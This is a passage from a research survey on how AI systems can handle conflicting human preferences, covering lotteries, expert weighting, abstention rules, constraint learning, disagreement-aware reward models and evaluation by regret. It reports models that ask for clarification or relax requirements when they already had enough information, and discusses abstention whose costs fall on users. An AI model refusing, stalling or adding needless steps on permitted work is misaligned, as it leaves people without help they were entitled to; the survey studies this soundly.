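Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can preserve minority preferences. I think that reading is too generous, because the mixing, like the cycles in their model, reflects chance differences in a small panel. When people do differ systematically, one option may still beat every other, and the maximal lottery then always picks it. C beats both A and B, so the lottery always shows C, and the seven people who prefer something else never see their favorite. In the color example, it always picks blue, which two of the five people like least.

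Another idea is to give each group a share of the outcomes in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) estimates group sizes from comparisons and builds a policy that reflects them. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, and the limit depends on the group's size. A setting trades proportionality against picking the option that beats all others. The running example shows why someone might want that setting. An exactly proportional lottery amounts to imitating one of the nine people at random, which is worse for all three groups (t = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) than always showing C. The lottery's expected score is 0.56 for people at t = 0.8 and 0.49 for those at t = 0.2, while C gives everyone 0.6.

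*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a lottery chosen to protect the worst-off group. Its rule takes a separate table of pairwise results for each group and chooses the lottery whose worst result, against any option in any group, is as good as possible. If the only groups are the people who chose A and the people who chose B, the lottery shows A half the time, B half the time, and never C, because C loses to each group's favorite as completely as that group's least-liked answer does. So a rule that uses only wins and losses can't identify a good compromise when each group has a different favorite.

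Lotteries are also easier to accept for some decisions than for others. Few people would mind if a chatbot varied the length of its answers at random, but it would be hard to defend deciding at random, for each user, whether to give medical advice.

### Asking someone to set the weights

A developer can also let a person decide how to trade off the experts' objectives, as Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues do in *MORAL* (2022). The method first learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations, then trains a policy on a weighted sum of those rewards. To set the weights, it repeatedly has a person pick the better of two examples of behavior, and uses each answer to update a probability distribution over the weights with a Bradley–Terry model. It selects the pairs expected to be most informative. Peschl and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a delivery task and an emergency.

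Suppose the experts' rewards correspond to t = 0.8 and t = 0.2, and α is the weight on the first. The combined objective then has t = 0.2 + 0.6α. It favors A if α is above 2/3, B if α is below 1/3, and C in between. Asking the person to choose between A and C, and between B and C, is enough to tell which range they have in mind.

The combination is a weighted sum with no negative weights, so it can't override a preference that all the experts share. If one expert's learned reward is ten times too large, the person's answers about concrete behavior lead to a smaller weight on it, so nobody has to say in the abstract how one expert's satisfaction compares with another's.

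The person who answers the questions does make that comparison, though, so the result depends on who that person is. A wins if one of the four people who chose A sets the weights, and B wins if one of the three who chose B does. Asking all nine would bring back the original disagreement, now about α instead of t. MORAL therefore suits cases where someone has authority to decide, such as a hospital ethics board setting policy for its own robots, better than cases where the users disagree and none of them is in charge.

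## Declining to decide where people conflict

If nobody has the authority to trade one person's objective off against another's, a learner can limit itself to conclusions that all of the objectives support. It keeps each person's consistent set and treats x as at least as good as y only if

w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ 0 for every w in every person's consistent set.

If the condition fails in both directions, the learner abstains. To check the condition, the learner solves one linear program per person, which finds the lowest value of the left side over that person's set. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski apply this rule to a single decision-maker and call the result a necessary preference. If only some objectives in the set favor x, the preference is merely possible.

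### What the nine people agree on

Suppose the nine people also have a fourth answer, D = (0.2, 0.2), which scores 0.2 whatever t is. The table counts a tie as "at least as good".

| People included | Values of t in someone's set | Comparisons that hold for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 who chose A | 0.6 to 1 | A over B, C and D; C over B and D |
| The 6 who chose A or C | 0.4 to 1 | A over D; C over B and D |
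| All nine | 0 to 1 | C over D |

With all nine people, the learner can rule out D, but it can't choose among A, B and C. In the earlier tests for a shared objective, each new person could only shrink the set of objectives that fit everyone. Here the learner has to satisfy every objective in anyone's set, so each new person can only make it abstain more. Looser constraints have the same effect. If the learner allows the four people who chose A a slack of 0.1, their t can be as low as 0.5, and it can no longer rank A above C even for them.

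The one remaining conclusion is that C beats D. This follows because C is better on both features and the learner assumed from the start that nobody's weights are negative. It doesn't depend on the nine choices, which have ruled out no value of t, since every t from 0 to 1 is in somebody's set.

If each person's set contained a single objective, the rule would be Pareto dominance, under which x beats y when everyone agrees that it does. Larger sets make the rule stricter, because the learner also abstains when it is unsure what someone wants. Asking more questions can resolve that uncertainty. If the learner found out that the nine people are at t = 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, it would know that A and B are at least as good as D for everyone, but it still couldn't choose among A, B and C.

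For weighted sums, a comparison that holds at two values of t also holds at every value between them. The result for all nine people therefore depends only on the most extreme objectives, and the two people who chose C have no influence on it. In a large group, this means one careless answer can block a comparison that thousands of people support.

Slowinski, Mousseau and colleagues (2012) extended the method to groups by also recording which people each preference holds for. A developer could then require less than unanimity. C over B holds for six of the nine people, A over D for six, and C over A for five. A threshold of six rules out B and D but leaves A and C, and a threshold of five selects C. Lowering the threshold from nine to five turns the cautious rule into majority voting, and the developer has to decide how many objections to override.

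### Keeping a broad set of objectives when sources conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies a version of the problem with two sources of evidence about one person. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A learner will be confident about different objectives depending on whether it trusts her words or her behavior.

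Ordinary Bayesian updating would multiply the two likelihoods. Suppose one source estimates t = 0.8 and the other t = 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.05. If their errors are normal, the product is centered on t = 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.035. The learner is then more confident than it would be from either source alone, even though 0.5 is six of the original standard errors from each estimate.

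Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the learner to become less certain instead. They assume that it will have to act now, learn more later and avoid closing off options in the meantime, and they list four properties that its distribution over objectives should have:

- It includes every objective that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
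- It includes intermediate trade-offs. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, an assistant should also consider the flights in between.
- If both sources imply the same behavior, most objectives in the distribution should imply it too.
- The behavior that each source implies should come up about equally often.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), draws one objective at a time:

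1. Pick a random fraction b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs in which a fraction b pursue the first source's objective and the rest pursue the second's.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one objective whose behavior has the same average features as the whole set.

The average features lie between those of the two sources, so the resulting behavior earns at least as much under the true objective as the worse source would. This assumes the learner acts on its learned objective with the same degree of randomness as in the simulation.

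The guarantee covers behavior but not the objective. In the running example, suppose sources at t = 0.8 and t = 0.2 choose among only A, B and C, following the earlier Boltzmann model with scores multiplied by 10. If half the runs come from each source, A and B each appear 44% of the time and C appears 12%. A single objective can reproduce these frequencies only by giving both features a weight of about −0.65, so that A and B tie and C comes last. These weights resemble the absurd (−1, −1) from the first section. They cause no problems while the options stay the same, but if D becomes available, this objective ranks it first.

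Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a learner moving to a new environment needs a distribution that contains the true objective. For this they offer a broader variant, MIRD-IF, which simulates runs for every combination of feature weights in which each weight comes from one source or the other. In the example, this adds the weights (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2), both of which favor C. MIRD-IF satisfies the first two properties but may not satisfy the third, because it includes behavior that neither source recommends.

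The experiments used a small grid world with one jar of flour. The agent could irreversibly turn the flour into dough and then into cake or toast, or directly into pasta. The planner penalized any action that would reduce what the agent could still achieve under the objectives in the distribution. One source strongly rewarded cake, the other strongly rewarded toast, and both mildly rewarded pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, in case the strong rewards for cake and toast were both wrong and the person wanted pasta.

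Both responses are reasonable, and no method can produce both from the same inputs. The choice depends on how much the developer trusts the sources. In another test, one source rewarded only cake and the other only toast, with rewards of different sizes. The two MIRD methods were the least likely to let the larger reward determine the behavior, though they sometimes did nothing when they could have made dough. These are toy results, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test how well the distributions support asking questions.

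*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) has an algorithm that combines several AI models and abstains explicitly. In the version with two models, it picks one at random and draws an answer y from it. It then shows y with probability

(the lower of the two models' probabilities of y) / (their average),

and otherwise tries again, up to R times, before abstaining. Applied to the same two sources, it nearly always rejects A and B, because one source almost never picks them, and always accepts C. With R = 10, it abstains about 27% of the time, and about 96% of the answers it does show are C. So it can find a compromise that is neither source's favorite, provided that both sources would sometimes choose it. Raising R reduces abstention but also weakens the safety guarantee.

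### Shared limits, different goals

People who want different things may still respect the same limits. Drivers at an intersection are going to different places, but nearly all try to keep their distance from other cars. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that learns such limits without learning anyone's goal.

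Let f(π) be the expected feature totals of policy π. Each unknown limit has the form c·f(π) ≤ ξ, where c gives the cost of each feature and ξ is the most that the limit allows. CoCoRL permits every policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the k demonstrators' totals:

f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ), where every λ is nonnegative and they sum to one.

Geometrically, this set is the convex hull of the demonstrations. If every demonstrator's cost is at most a limit ξ, then the cost of π, which is a weighted average of theirs, is also at most ξ. This holds for any number of limits, even if the demonstrators are bad at their tasks.

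Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is safe. Any policy outside the hull could be forbidden by limits under which every demonstrator's behavior is optimal for some goal. A learner that has only these demonstrations must therefore avoid all policies outside the hull. As more people with varied goals provide demonstrations, the hull grows, and under further assumptions the loss from this caution shrinks to zero.

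Adding people makes the unanimity rule abstain more, because each person can veto a comparison, but it makes CoCoRL abstain less, because each demonstration adds to what is permitted. If A, B and C are the demonstrations, the hull is a triangle that excludes D, because nobody demonstrated anything so low on both features. It also excludes an answer with features (1, 1), which all nine people would consider at least as good as anything else available.

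Kim, Swamy and colleagues make a similar criticism in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, arguing that CoCoRL can only replay past behavior and could do very badly on a new task. They instead look for high-reward actions that experts passed up and infer that those actions are forbidden. This method can generalize further, but it requires knowing what each expert was trying to achieve.

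In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned limits from demonstrations of left and right turns, then rewarded the car for going straight. With CoCoRL, the car drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also performed well. With the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, the car usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. All the demonstrations were synthetic and safe; one reckless driver would enlarge the set of permitted behavior for everyone.

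For the same reason, the method seems better suited to driving than to judging AI responses. When annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a dangerous question, an answer isn't safe just because one of them prefers it.

### Predicting which new questions will divide people

A chatbot constantly receives prompts that no annotator has judged, so it can abstain on the divisive ones only if it can predict which those are. Ordinary reward models predict this poorly. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors found that even when trained on every individual label, these models predict about as large a reward gap for response pairs that divide annotators as for pairs they agree on.

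They therefore trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response. One kind predicts a mean and a variance, and flags a pair of responses as divisive when their means are close relative to the spread. Another predicts how likely an annotator is to give each score from 1 to 5, and flags a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

The measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table also gives each model's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices.

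| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. That is a real gain, but an AUROC of 0.648 is still weak for a detector. If its scores for divisive pairs and for other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the divisive pairs will also flag about 30% of the others. When 15% of pairs are divisive and people agree on the rest, roughly three quarters of the flagged pairs would be false alarms.

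One difficulty is that pairwise data don't fully determine the variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, consider the model

P(x beats y) = Φ((r(x) − r(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where r is the mean reward, s is its standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged. The data therefore can't show how large the variances are.

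This ambiguity alone shouldn't prevent a model from finding divisive pairs, because rescaling everything leaves the order of their scores unchanged. A more serious ambiguity arises when a dataset has only one comparison per prompt. A 60% win rate could reflect either a small gap with little disagreement or a gap ten times as large with ten times the spread. If prompts share no features, the learner can fit a different scale to each pair.

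The proposed remedy adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, called anchors, which record whether it is better than a low threshold and whether it is better than a high one. The probabilities of a yes on each label together determine the mean and standard deviation of the values people assign to the response. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people would put a response above the first and 50% above the second. Then the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2. If instead 98% would put it above the low threshold, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only about 1.

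In the experiments, however, the anchors came from other reward models and AI judges, not from people. A model can learn about quality from such labels, but not about how much people differ. Results for a model trained on MultiPref with anchors from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash fit this reading. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, was 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, its accuracy was 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

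Even a perfect estimate of how people's answers split wouldn't reveal why they split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish two firm camps from people who answer at random or would rather not choose. A learner can measure how much of the disagreement is stable by asking the same people the same question again. If two different people disagree 50% of the time and one person disagrees with their own earlier answer 20% of the time, the 30-point gap comes from lasting differences between people. An option to decline shows how many people have no preference.

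The paper turns these estimates into a rule. The system asks a question or abstains when many people decline to choose, personalizes when lasting differences are large, and otherwise treats the disagreement as noise. In simulations, the rule worked well only with both repeats and the option to decline. The simulations used 512 anonymous answers per question, but most preference datasets have fewer than five. A real system would have to combine data from similar questions, which assumes that they all involve the same kind of disagreement.

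### Asking the user

If a system serves one person at a time, it can often resolve a conflict by asking what that person wants. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when asking is necessary. The system should act if some action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. It should ask if each possible preference allows an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them. If no action satisfies the user's requirements, asking about preferences won't help, so the system should propose relaxing a requirement.

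In a test of language models on 4,320 problems, such as choosing an apartment or scheduling a meeting, GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it already had enough information to act, and Claude-5-Sonnet showed the same pattern. So these models mostly recognized when they needed to ask a question or relax a requirement, but they also asked or relaxed requirements when they didn't need to.

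In ordinary question answering, language models have the opposite problem. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they can recognize ambiguous questions but typically answer more than 95% of the time. Even the models most inclined to ask did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions without context. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, since the problems in the first study explicitly offered asking as an option. Li, Lin and their co-authors also found that specifying the response format changed the models' decisions. On pairs of similar problems where only one required intervention, GPT-6-Astra got both right 98% of the time with the explicit format and 77% without it.

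Some systems ask the user for clarification when a model's answers vary. *CLAIM* (2026) samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. A second model checks whether the question lacks essential information. When the two signals conflict, a third model decides. But answers can vary either because the question is ambiguous or because the model doesn't know the facts, and *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found that models sometimes invent an ambiguity to explain variation that came from their own factual errors. Neither kind of variation measures whether people disagree, since a model could give the same one-sided answer every time to a question its users disagree about.

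Developers may also train models out of this behavior, because automated judges tend to give it lower scores. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors used an AI judge to compare responses to prompts that had divided annotators over whether to comply or refuse. The judge preferred complying in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%. On underspecified prompts, responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for responses that covered several interpretations.

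Zhang, Wang and their co-authors then used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Twenty-one involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge always preferred complying. In six other cases, a model asked the user to clarify, and that response lost in five of them. These samples are small, and covering several interpretations may be more useful than asking a question. But the judge's preference for complying is harder to defend when the annotators were split. They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would keep the benchmarks from penalizing cautious systems, but it wouldn't reward those systems for abstaining at the right time.

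### Abstaining has an outcome too

The main objection to all of these methods is that declining to decide still has consequences. A chatbot that refuses gives the people who wanted a refusal what they asked for. In CoCoRL's driving experiments, when the optimizer couldn't find a policy within the permitted set, a default controller kept the car stopped before the intersection. The stopped car violated no constraints and earned no reward, but on a real road it would hold up everyone behind it.

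Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* builds this bias into a theory of choice by assuming that people leave the status quo only for something they definitely prefer. If D is the default for the nine people, they all accept a move to C. But if the default is A, B or C, at least one person objects to each alternative, so the default stays. If a developer happened to start with A, the four people who chose it would get their favorite forever. The rule also gives anyone who likes the default a reason to exaggerate their objections to the alternatives.

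A developer could deliberately choose a default, and C is the obvious one because it gives everyone a score of 0.6. But choosing C over A and B requires a way to compare options when people disagree, such as a majority vote or a rule that protects the worst-off, and the cautious rule doesn't provide one. Adding such a rule only for cases of disagreement can cause another problem. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) considers experts with different beliefs who follow unanimity where they can and otherwise pick the policy with the best worst-case expected result. They can end up making choices that they will later regret, whatever they learn in the meantime.

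A better reply is that some defaults keep more options open than others. Making dough and then waiting does little harm if Alice will soon say what she wants. This works when the missing information exists. When people really want different things, waiting won't reveal a common objective, though it may give the system time to find out whom it is serving or let someone with authority decide.

The case for abstaining also depends on the stakes. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't maximize a single objective function, and explores partially ordered or uncertain objectives instead. That seems reasonable for a medical system that can refer a hard case to a doctor. It is much less persuasive when people disagree about how long a chatbot's answer should be, because asking the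 user might annoy them more than a slightly long reply would.

If scores are comparable across people, a developer can estimate whether a question is worth asking. If the nine people are placed at t = 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 according to their choices, showing everyone C gives an average loss of 0.16 compared with showing each person their favorite. Asking first is then worthwhile only if the burden of the question is less than 0.16. If the developer would otherwise show everyone D, the average loss is 0.56, so even a fairly annoying question would be worth asking.

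## Testing the four responses on the same people

Researchers have mostly tested each response on data that suits it. Declared bounds did well with demonstrators who shared a goal, and grouping did well in simulated societies made up of groups. To find out which response works best for a given set of people, a developer has to test all four on those people and score the results the same way.

### What a fair comparison needs

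All the judgments of a test item have to stay out of training, so holding out judgments at random isn't enough. If nine people judged the same pair of responses and eight of those judgments are in the training data, a model can often predict the ninth by memorizing which response won. Some people should stay out of training too, because a deployed system mostly serves people who never annotated anything. Before the test, these newcomers can answer the same small number of questions for each method. In *CoPL* (2025), 100 new users supply 8 or 16 annotations each, and the test uses 50 further pairs per user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits 1,287 PRISM participants in half and treats one half as newcomers.

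The score should be each person's regret under their own judgments. Suppose that, of the nine people, those who chose A are at t = 0.8, those who chose B are at t = 0.2, and those who chose C are at t = 0.5. Suppose also that the system gives the default answer D = (0.2, 0.2) while it waits.

| What the system shows | Average regret | Regret of the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's favorite | 0 | 0 |
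| C for everyone | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| A for everyone | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| The favorite of one of the nine, picked at random | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| D for everyone | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Always showing A and picking a random person's favorite lead to nearly the same average regret, but always showing A is almost twice as bad for the people who chose B. Counting how often people get their first choice would be even more misleading than the average, because A would score 44% and C only 22%, although C leaves people with less regret.

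With real annotators nobody knows t, so the test participants have to rate or rank all the candidate responses. Ratings again raise the problem of comparing scales between people, and rankings don't show how large the regret is. Estimating each person's objective from their other answers requires less work from participants, but mistakes in the estimate affect the score.

People's inconsistency also limits how well any method can do. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyze data on who should receive a kidney. In these data, 23% of the comparisons repeat a question the respondent had already seen. People chose differently on 6.9% of the repeats, and they conclude that no model of an individual could be more than 93.1% accurate on them. That is right if 6.9% of answers depart from the person's usual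 choice. But if 6.9% of repeats contradict an earlier answer, the limit is higher, because only one of the two answers departs from the usual choice. Someone who departs from their usual choice with probability e contradicts themselves with probability 2e(1 − e), so e would be about 3.6% and the limit about 96.4%.

A system that abstains can look very accurate by answering only easy questions, so evaluators should plot its accuracy against how often it abstains. Suppose nine people agree on 60 questions and split five to four on another 40. Giving everyone the majority's answer matches 82% of their judgments. Abstaining on the 40 divisive questions raises this to 100% on the other 60, whereas abstaining on 40 random questions would leave it at about 82%. The gap between the system's curve and the curve for random abstention measures how well the system detects conflict. Evaluators should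 also count the regret of whatever people get instead when the system abstains.

### Why majority labels favor a pooled fit

Developers often merge several people's answers into one majority label and then test models against it. Suppose the nine people compare all three pairs of answers, and the two who chose C split on A versus B. They make 27 judgments, and 16 agree with the majority.

| Model | Matches majority labels | Matches people's own answers | Matches answers of those who chose B |
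|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking for everyone: C, A, B | 100% | 59% | 33% |
| A perfect model of each person | 59% | 100% | 100% |

Testing against majority labels ranks the two models in the wrong order. A model that doesn't know whose answer it is predicting has to make the same prediction for everyone, so the best it can do on any pair is match the majority. If it does this on every pair, it gets a perfect score, while a model that correctly predicts a dissenter's answer is marked wrong.

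### Pooled and personalized models

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of training reward models on three datasets and reported accuracy for each user. In one dataset, five human annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. The majority label matched each annotator's own choice 81–87% of the time, so personalization could add little accuracy, and nearly all the methods did about equally well.

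The large differences, of up to 36%, came from datasets with artificial users. In one of these, the "users" are eight reward models, and the majority label matches one of them only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's preferences poorly, while training a separate model for each user worked well. A third method, which learns individual preferences while sharing data between users, had the best average accuracy on all three datasets but only partly succeeded for this user, for whom a separate model worked better.

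Dong, Hu and their co-authors also tested newcomers with 30 to 300 comparisons each. Giving a newcomer the model of the most similar existing user worked only marginally better than using the pooled model. A method trained specifically to adapt from a few examples performed nearly as well as individual models trained on far more data. But most PRISM participants made fewer than 30 comparisons. On the artificial datasets, training on individual preferences also reduced scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, a loss that accuracy doesn't measure.

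On PRISM, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an accuracy of 65.3% over all samples and 65.2% when every user group counts equally. It interprets the small difference as evidence that the model performs consistently across groups, but accuracy for individual groups ranged from about 58% to 75%. The two averages can match even when some groups do much worse than others, as long as small groups don't systematically do worse.

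Methods are also hard to compare on PRISM. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) notes that its method can't use the original data directly because participants didn't judge the same prompts. If the candidate responses reflect similar values, as Zhang, Milli and their co-authors found, a pooled model may do about as well as a personalized one only because participants had little to disagree about.

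### Pooling, averaging and protecting people from harm

An analysis of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators by Wojtowicz and colleagues comes closest to directly testing rules for combining objectives. They fitted a weighted-sum objective with 15 features to each annotator's choices, then computed how much better or worse off each annotator would be under several rules than if the system picked one of two responses at random. The rules include maximizing the average, using a pooled fit, and following one annotator picked at random (a "random dictatorship").

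Under all three rules, some annotators did worse than with random picks. A fourth rule maximizes the average while keeping everyone at or above a floor. It protected these annotators but lowered the average, by more as the floor rose. Most of this loss came from a small number of people for whom the floor constrained the result.

The paper also proves that when a system picks responses with the probabilities predicted by a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, people are on average exactly as well off as if it answered each question by asking a random annotator. If annotators never make mistakes and each is equally likely to judge every question, this is the random dictatorship, which loses 26.0% of the best achievable average on Community Alignment. The loss was 15.7% for kidney allocation and 41.8% for trolley problems, where majorities were narrower.

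Part of this loss comes from randomizing. Suppose 80% of people prefer x to y, and all their preferences are equally strong. Compared with picking at random, showing x 80% of the time gains 40% less than always showing x. Many real systems favor high-scoring responses much more strongly than this, so we can't infer their loss from the 26.0% figure.

The comparison also has no held-out test, because the objectives used to score the rules were fitted to the annotators' choices on the same items the rules decide. In a separate check on held-out choices, the fitted objectives predicted 74.5% of each annotator's answers, so some of the people who appear to be harmed may just have badly estimated objectives.

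### Does preserving disagreement help?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) compared ways of handling disagreement among raters before training. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five AI responses to gender-related prompts. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters. The researchers then trained seven language models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the results.

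| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater per response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, which Ali and colleagues see as evidence that disagreement is useful information. But averaging did almost as well, even though, like majority voting, it reduces each response's ratings to a single number. The advantage over majority voting may therefore come from preserving how strongly people felt rather than who disagreed. The unanimous condition is hard to interpret because raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, leaving only about 260 for training.

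The experiment also measures toxicity rather than what the raters wanted. The men in the study rated the same responses as less toxic than the women did, but the test counts any reduction in toxicity as an improvement for everyone. A developer can learn from the experiment how to make a model less toxic, but not which method leaves raters with the least regret.

### Robots and conflicting demonstrations

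*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on people's comparisons of simulated robot movements. The PrefMoE model combines four scoring modules, called experts, and a router sets each expert's weight. With one expert, the model is identical to the baseline, PrefMMT. The researchers trained a controller on each learned reward and measured how well the controller did the actual task.

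With labels from 100 annotators, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 on six walking and running tasks, compared with 77.4 for PrefMMT. When Yuan and colleagues took the same number of comparisons from only 10 annotators, the difference between the two methods was negligible. They conclude that a mixture of experts becomes more useful as annotators become more diverse.

However, PrefMoE is a more flexible pooled fit and doesn't sort people into groups. Its router's input includes the movement but not who judged it, so PrefMoE makes the same prediction for two annotators who disagree about the same pair. Its lead over PrefMMT also grew from 7 points to about 17 when the researchers reversed an extra 30% of labels at random. PrefMoE still scored about 74, while PrefMMT fell to 57. The annotator experiment therefore can't show whether PrefMoE handles real disagreement or is just less affected by random errors.

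In *Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Koev, Cavalcante Siebert and Mone tested a single learned objective on demonstrations from artificial agents with different rewards. On a moon-landing task, the learner scored 263.9 with consistent demonstrations and 274.3 with an even mix of two conflicting kinds. With 40/60, 25/75 and 10/90 mixes, it scored 179.8, 214.5 and 225.4. The standard deviations were between 50 and 113, so the ratio had no clear effect on the score.

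How the learner resolved conflict also varied by environment. Koev and colleagues report that it averaged two preferences about engine use in a version of the landing task, though its use of the side engines didn't change steadily with the mix. In a task with gems and gold, it pursued only one of the two. The final reward was 1.0 for most mixes, compared with 1.8 for the control. A single reward can't show which demonstrators lost out, so a better test would score the learned behavior under both of the original rewards.

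Two Delft theses also describe problems with pooled demonstrations. Labbé (2023), in *Conflicting demonstrations in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that severe conflicts made it harder for a maximum-entropy learner to recover rewards. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, argues that a single reward learned from calm and aggressive drivers typically becomes an arbitrary average. Koev proposes letting the designer choose how considerate the car should be, which means the designer settles the disagreement rather than the drivers.

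### The comparisons nobody has made

Of the six possible pairs among the four responses, only loosening versus grouping and loosening versus voting have had anything close to a direct test. Even those comparisons use an ordinary pooled fit for loosening. No published study appears to have set each person's slack from their own retest errors and compared the result with personalized models.

Nobody appears to have compared grouping with voting, or abstaining with any of the other three responses, on the same people and by those people's own judgments. The driving experiments with CoCoRL come closest to such a test of abstaining, but they measured safety and reward on a new task, not how much regret each demonstrator would have.

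Grouping and voting are worth comparing because a company can often choose between building a personalized product, which would use grouping, and setting one default for everyone, which would use voting. A comparison could show how much personalization reduces regret, and whether the reduction is worth the extra questions and the possible loss of safety.

### A proposed order of checks

The responses address different causes of conflict, so a developer could use them in sequence. Nobody has tested the full sequence proposed below.

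1. Ask each person some questions more than once and estimate how often they slip.
2. Look for one objective that contradicts nobody more often than their slips could explain. If there is one, use it.
3. If stable differences remain, sort people into groups that pass the same test, and check the groups on new questions. Where the system can treat people differently, give each group its own objective.
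4. Where one decision binds everyone, apply several voting rules chosen in advance.
5. If the rules disagree and waiting is cheap, abstain. If waiting is expensive, use a tie-breaker chosen before the vote.

Suppose each of the nine people compares every pair of answers ten times, with other questions in between. The four who chose A pick A over C nine times in ten, and the three who chose B pick B over C equally often. Two answers from the same person to the same question then disagree 18% of the time, which implies a slip rate of 10%. If someone with that slip rate really preferred C, the chance of picking A at least nine times out of ten would be about one in 100 million. So slips can't explain the conflict, and no single t passes the second check.

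The two people who chose C form a third group: they consistently prefer C to A and B but switch back and forth between A and B, as someone at t = 0.5 would. If the other seven had also switched back and forth between their first choice and C, the second check could have produced a single objective near t = 0.5, with C as the answer.

With three groups, a chatbot that can identify its user can show each person their favorite. Ten repeats per pair make the groups easy to find here, but real data are much sparser. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) argues for learning the groups and their objectives together when data are sparse, because a separate model of each person is then too unreliable to use for sorting people into groups.

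If the developer needs one answer for everyone, the fourth check applies. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses four voting rules: plurality, Borda, Copeland and instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices. Among the nine people, C wins under Borda and Copeland, while A wins under plurality. Instant runoff removes C first, and A then wins if one of the two people who chose C prefers A to B and the other prefers B to A.

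Freedman found the same division in simulations. Juries of 30 artificial people, with moral values meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, voted on responses to three questions. When all the jurors came from one century, in seven of nine cases the four rules usually picked the same winner. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the four rules picked the same winner on only one question. On the other two, plurality and instant runoff favored one response while Borda and Copeland favored another.

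Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more for diverse juries. But the four rules agreed on all three questions for the 20th-century jurors, whose rankings were almost as unrelated as those of the mixed juries (average correlations of about 0.08 and 0.04, respectively). When the rules agree, the developer's choice among them doesn't affect the answer, but the people may still disagree with each other.

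The rules disagree for the nine people, so the last check is how much regret waiting would cause. If people get D in the meantime, their average regret is much higher than with A or C, and the retests have already shown that waiting wouldn't reveal a shared objective, so the developer should decide now. If the developer is willing to compare regret between people, they can break the tie by minimizing the regret of the worst-served group, which leads to C. They could also choose the response that the most people rank first, which is A.

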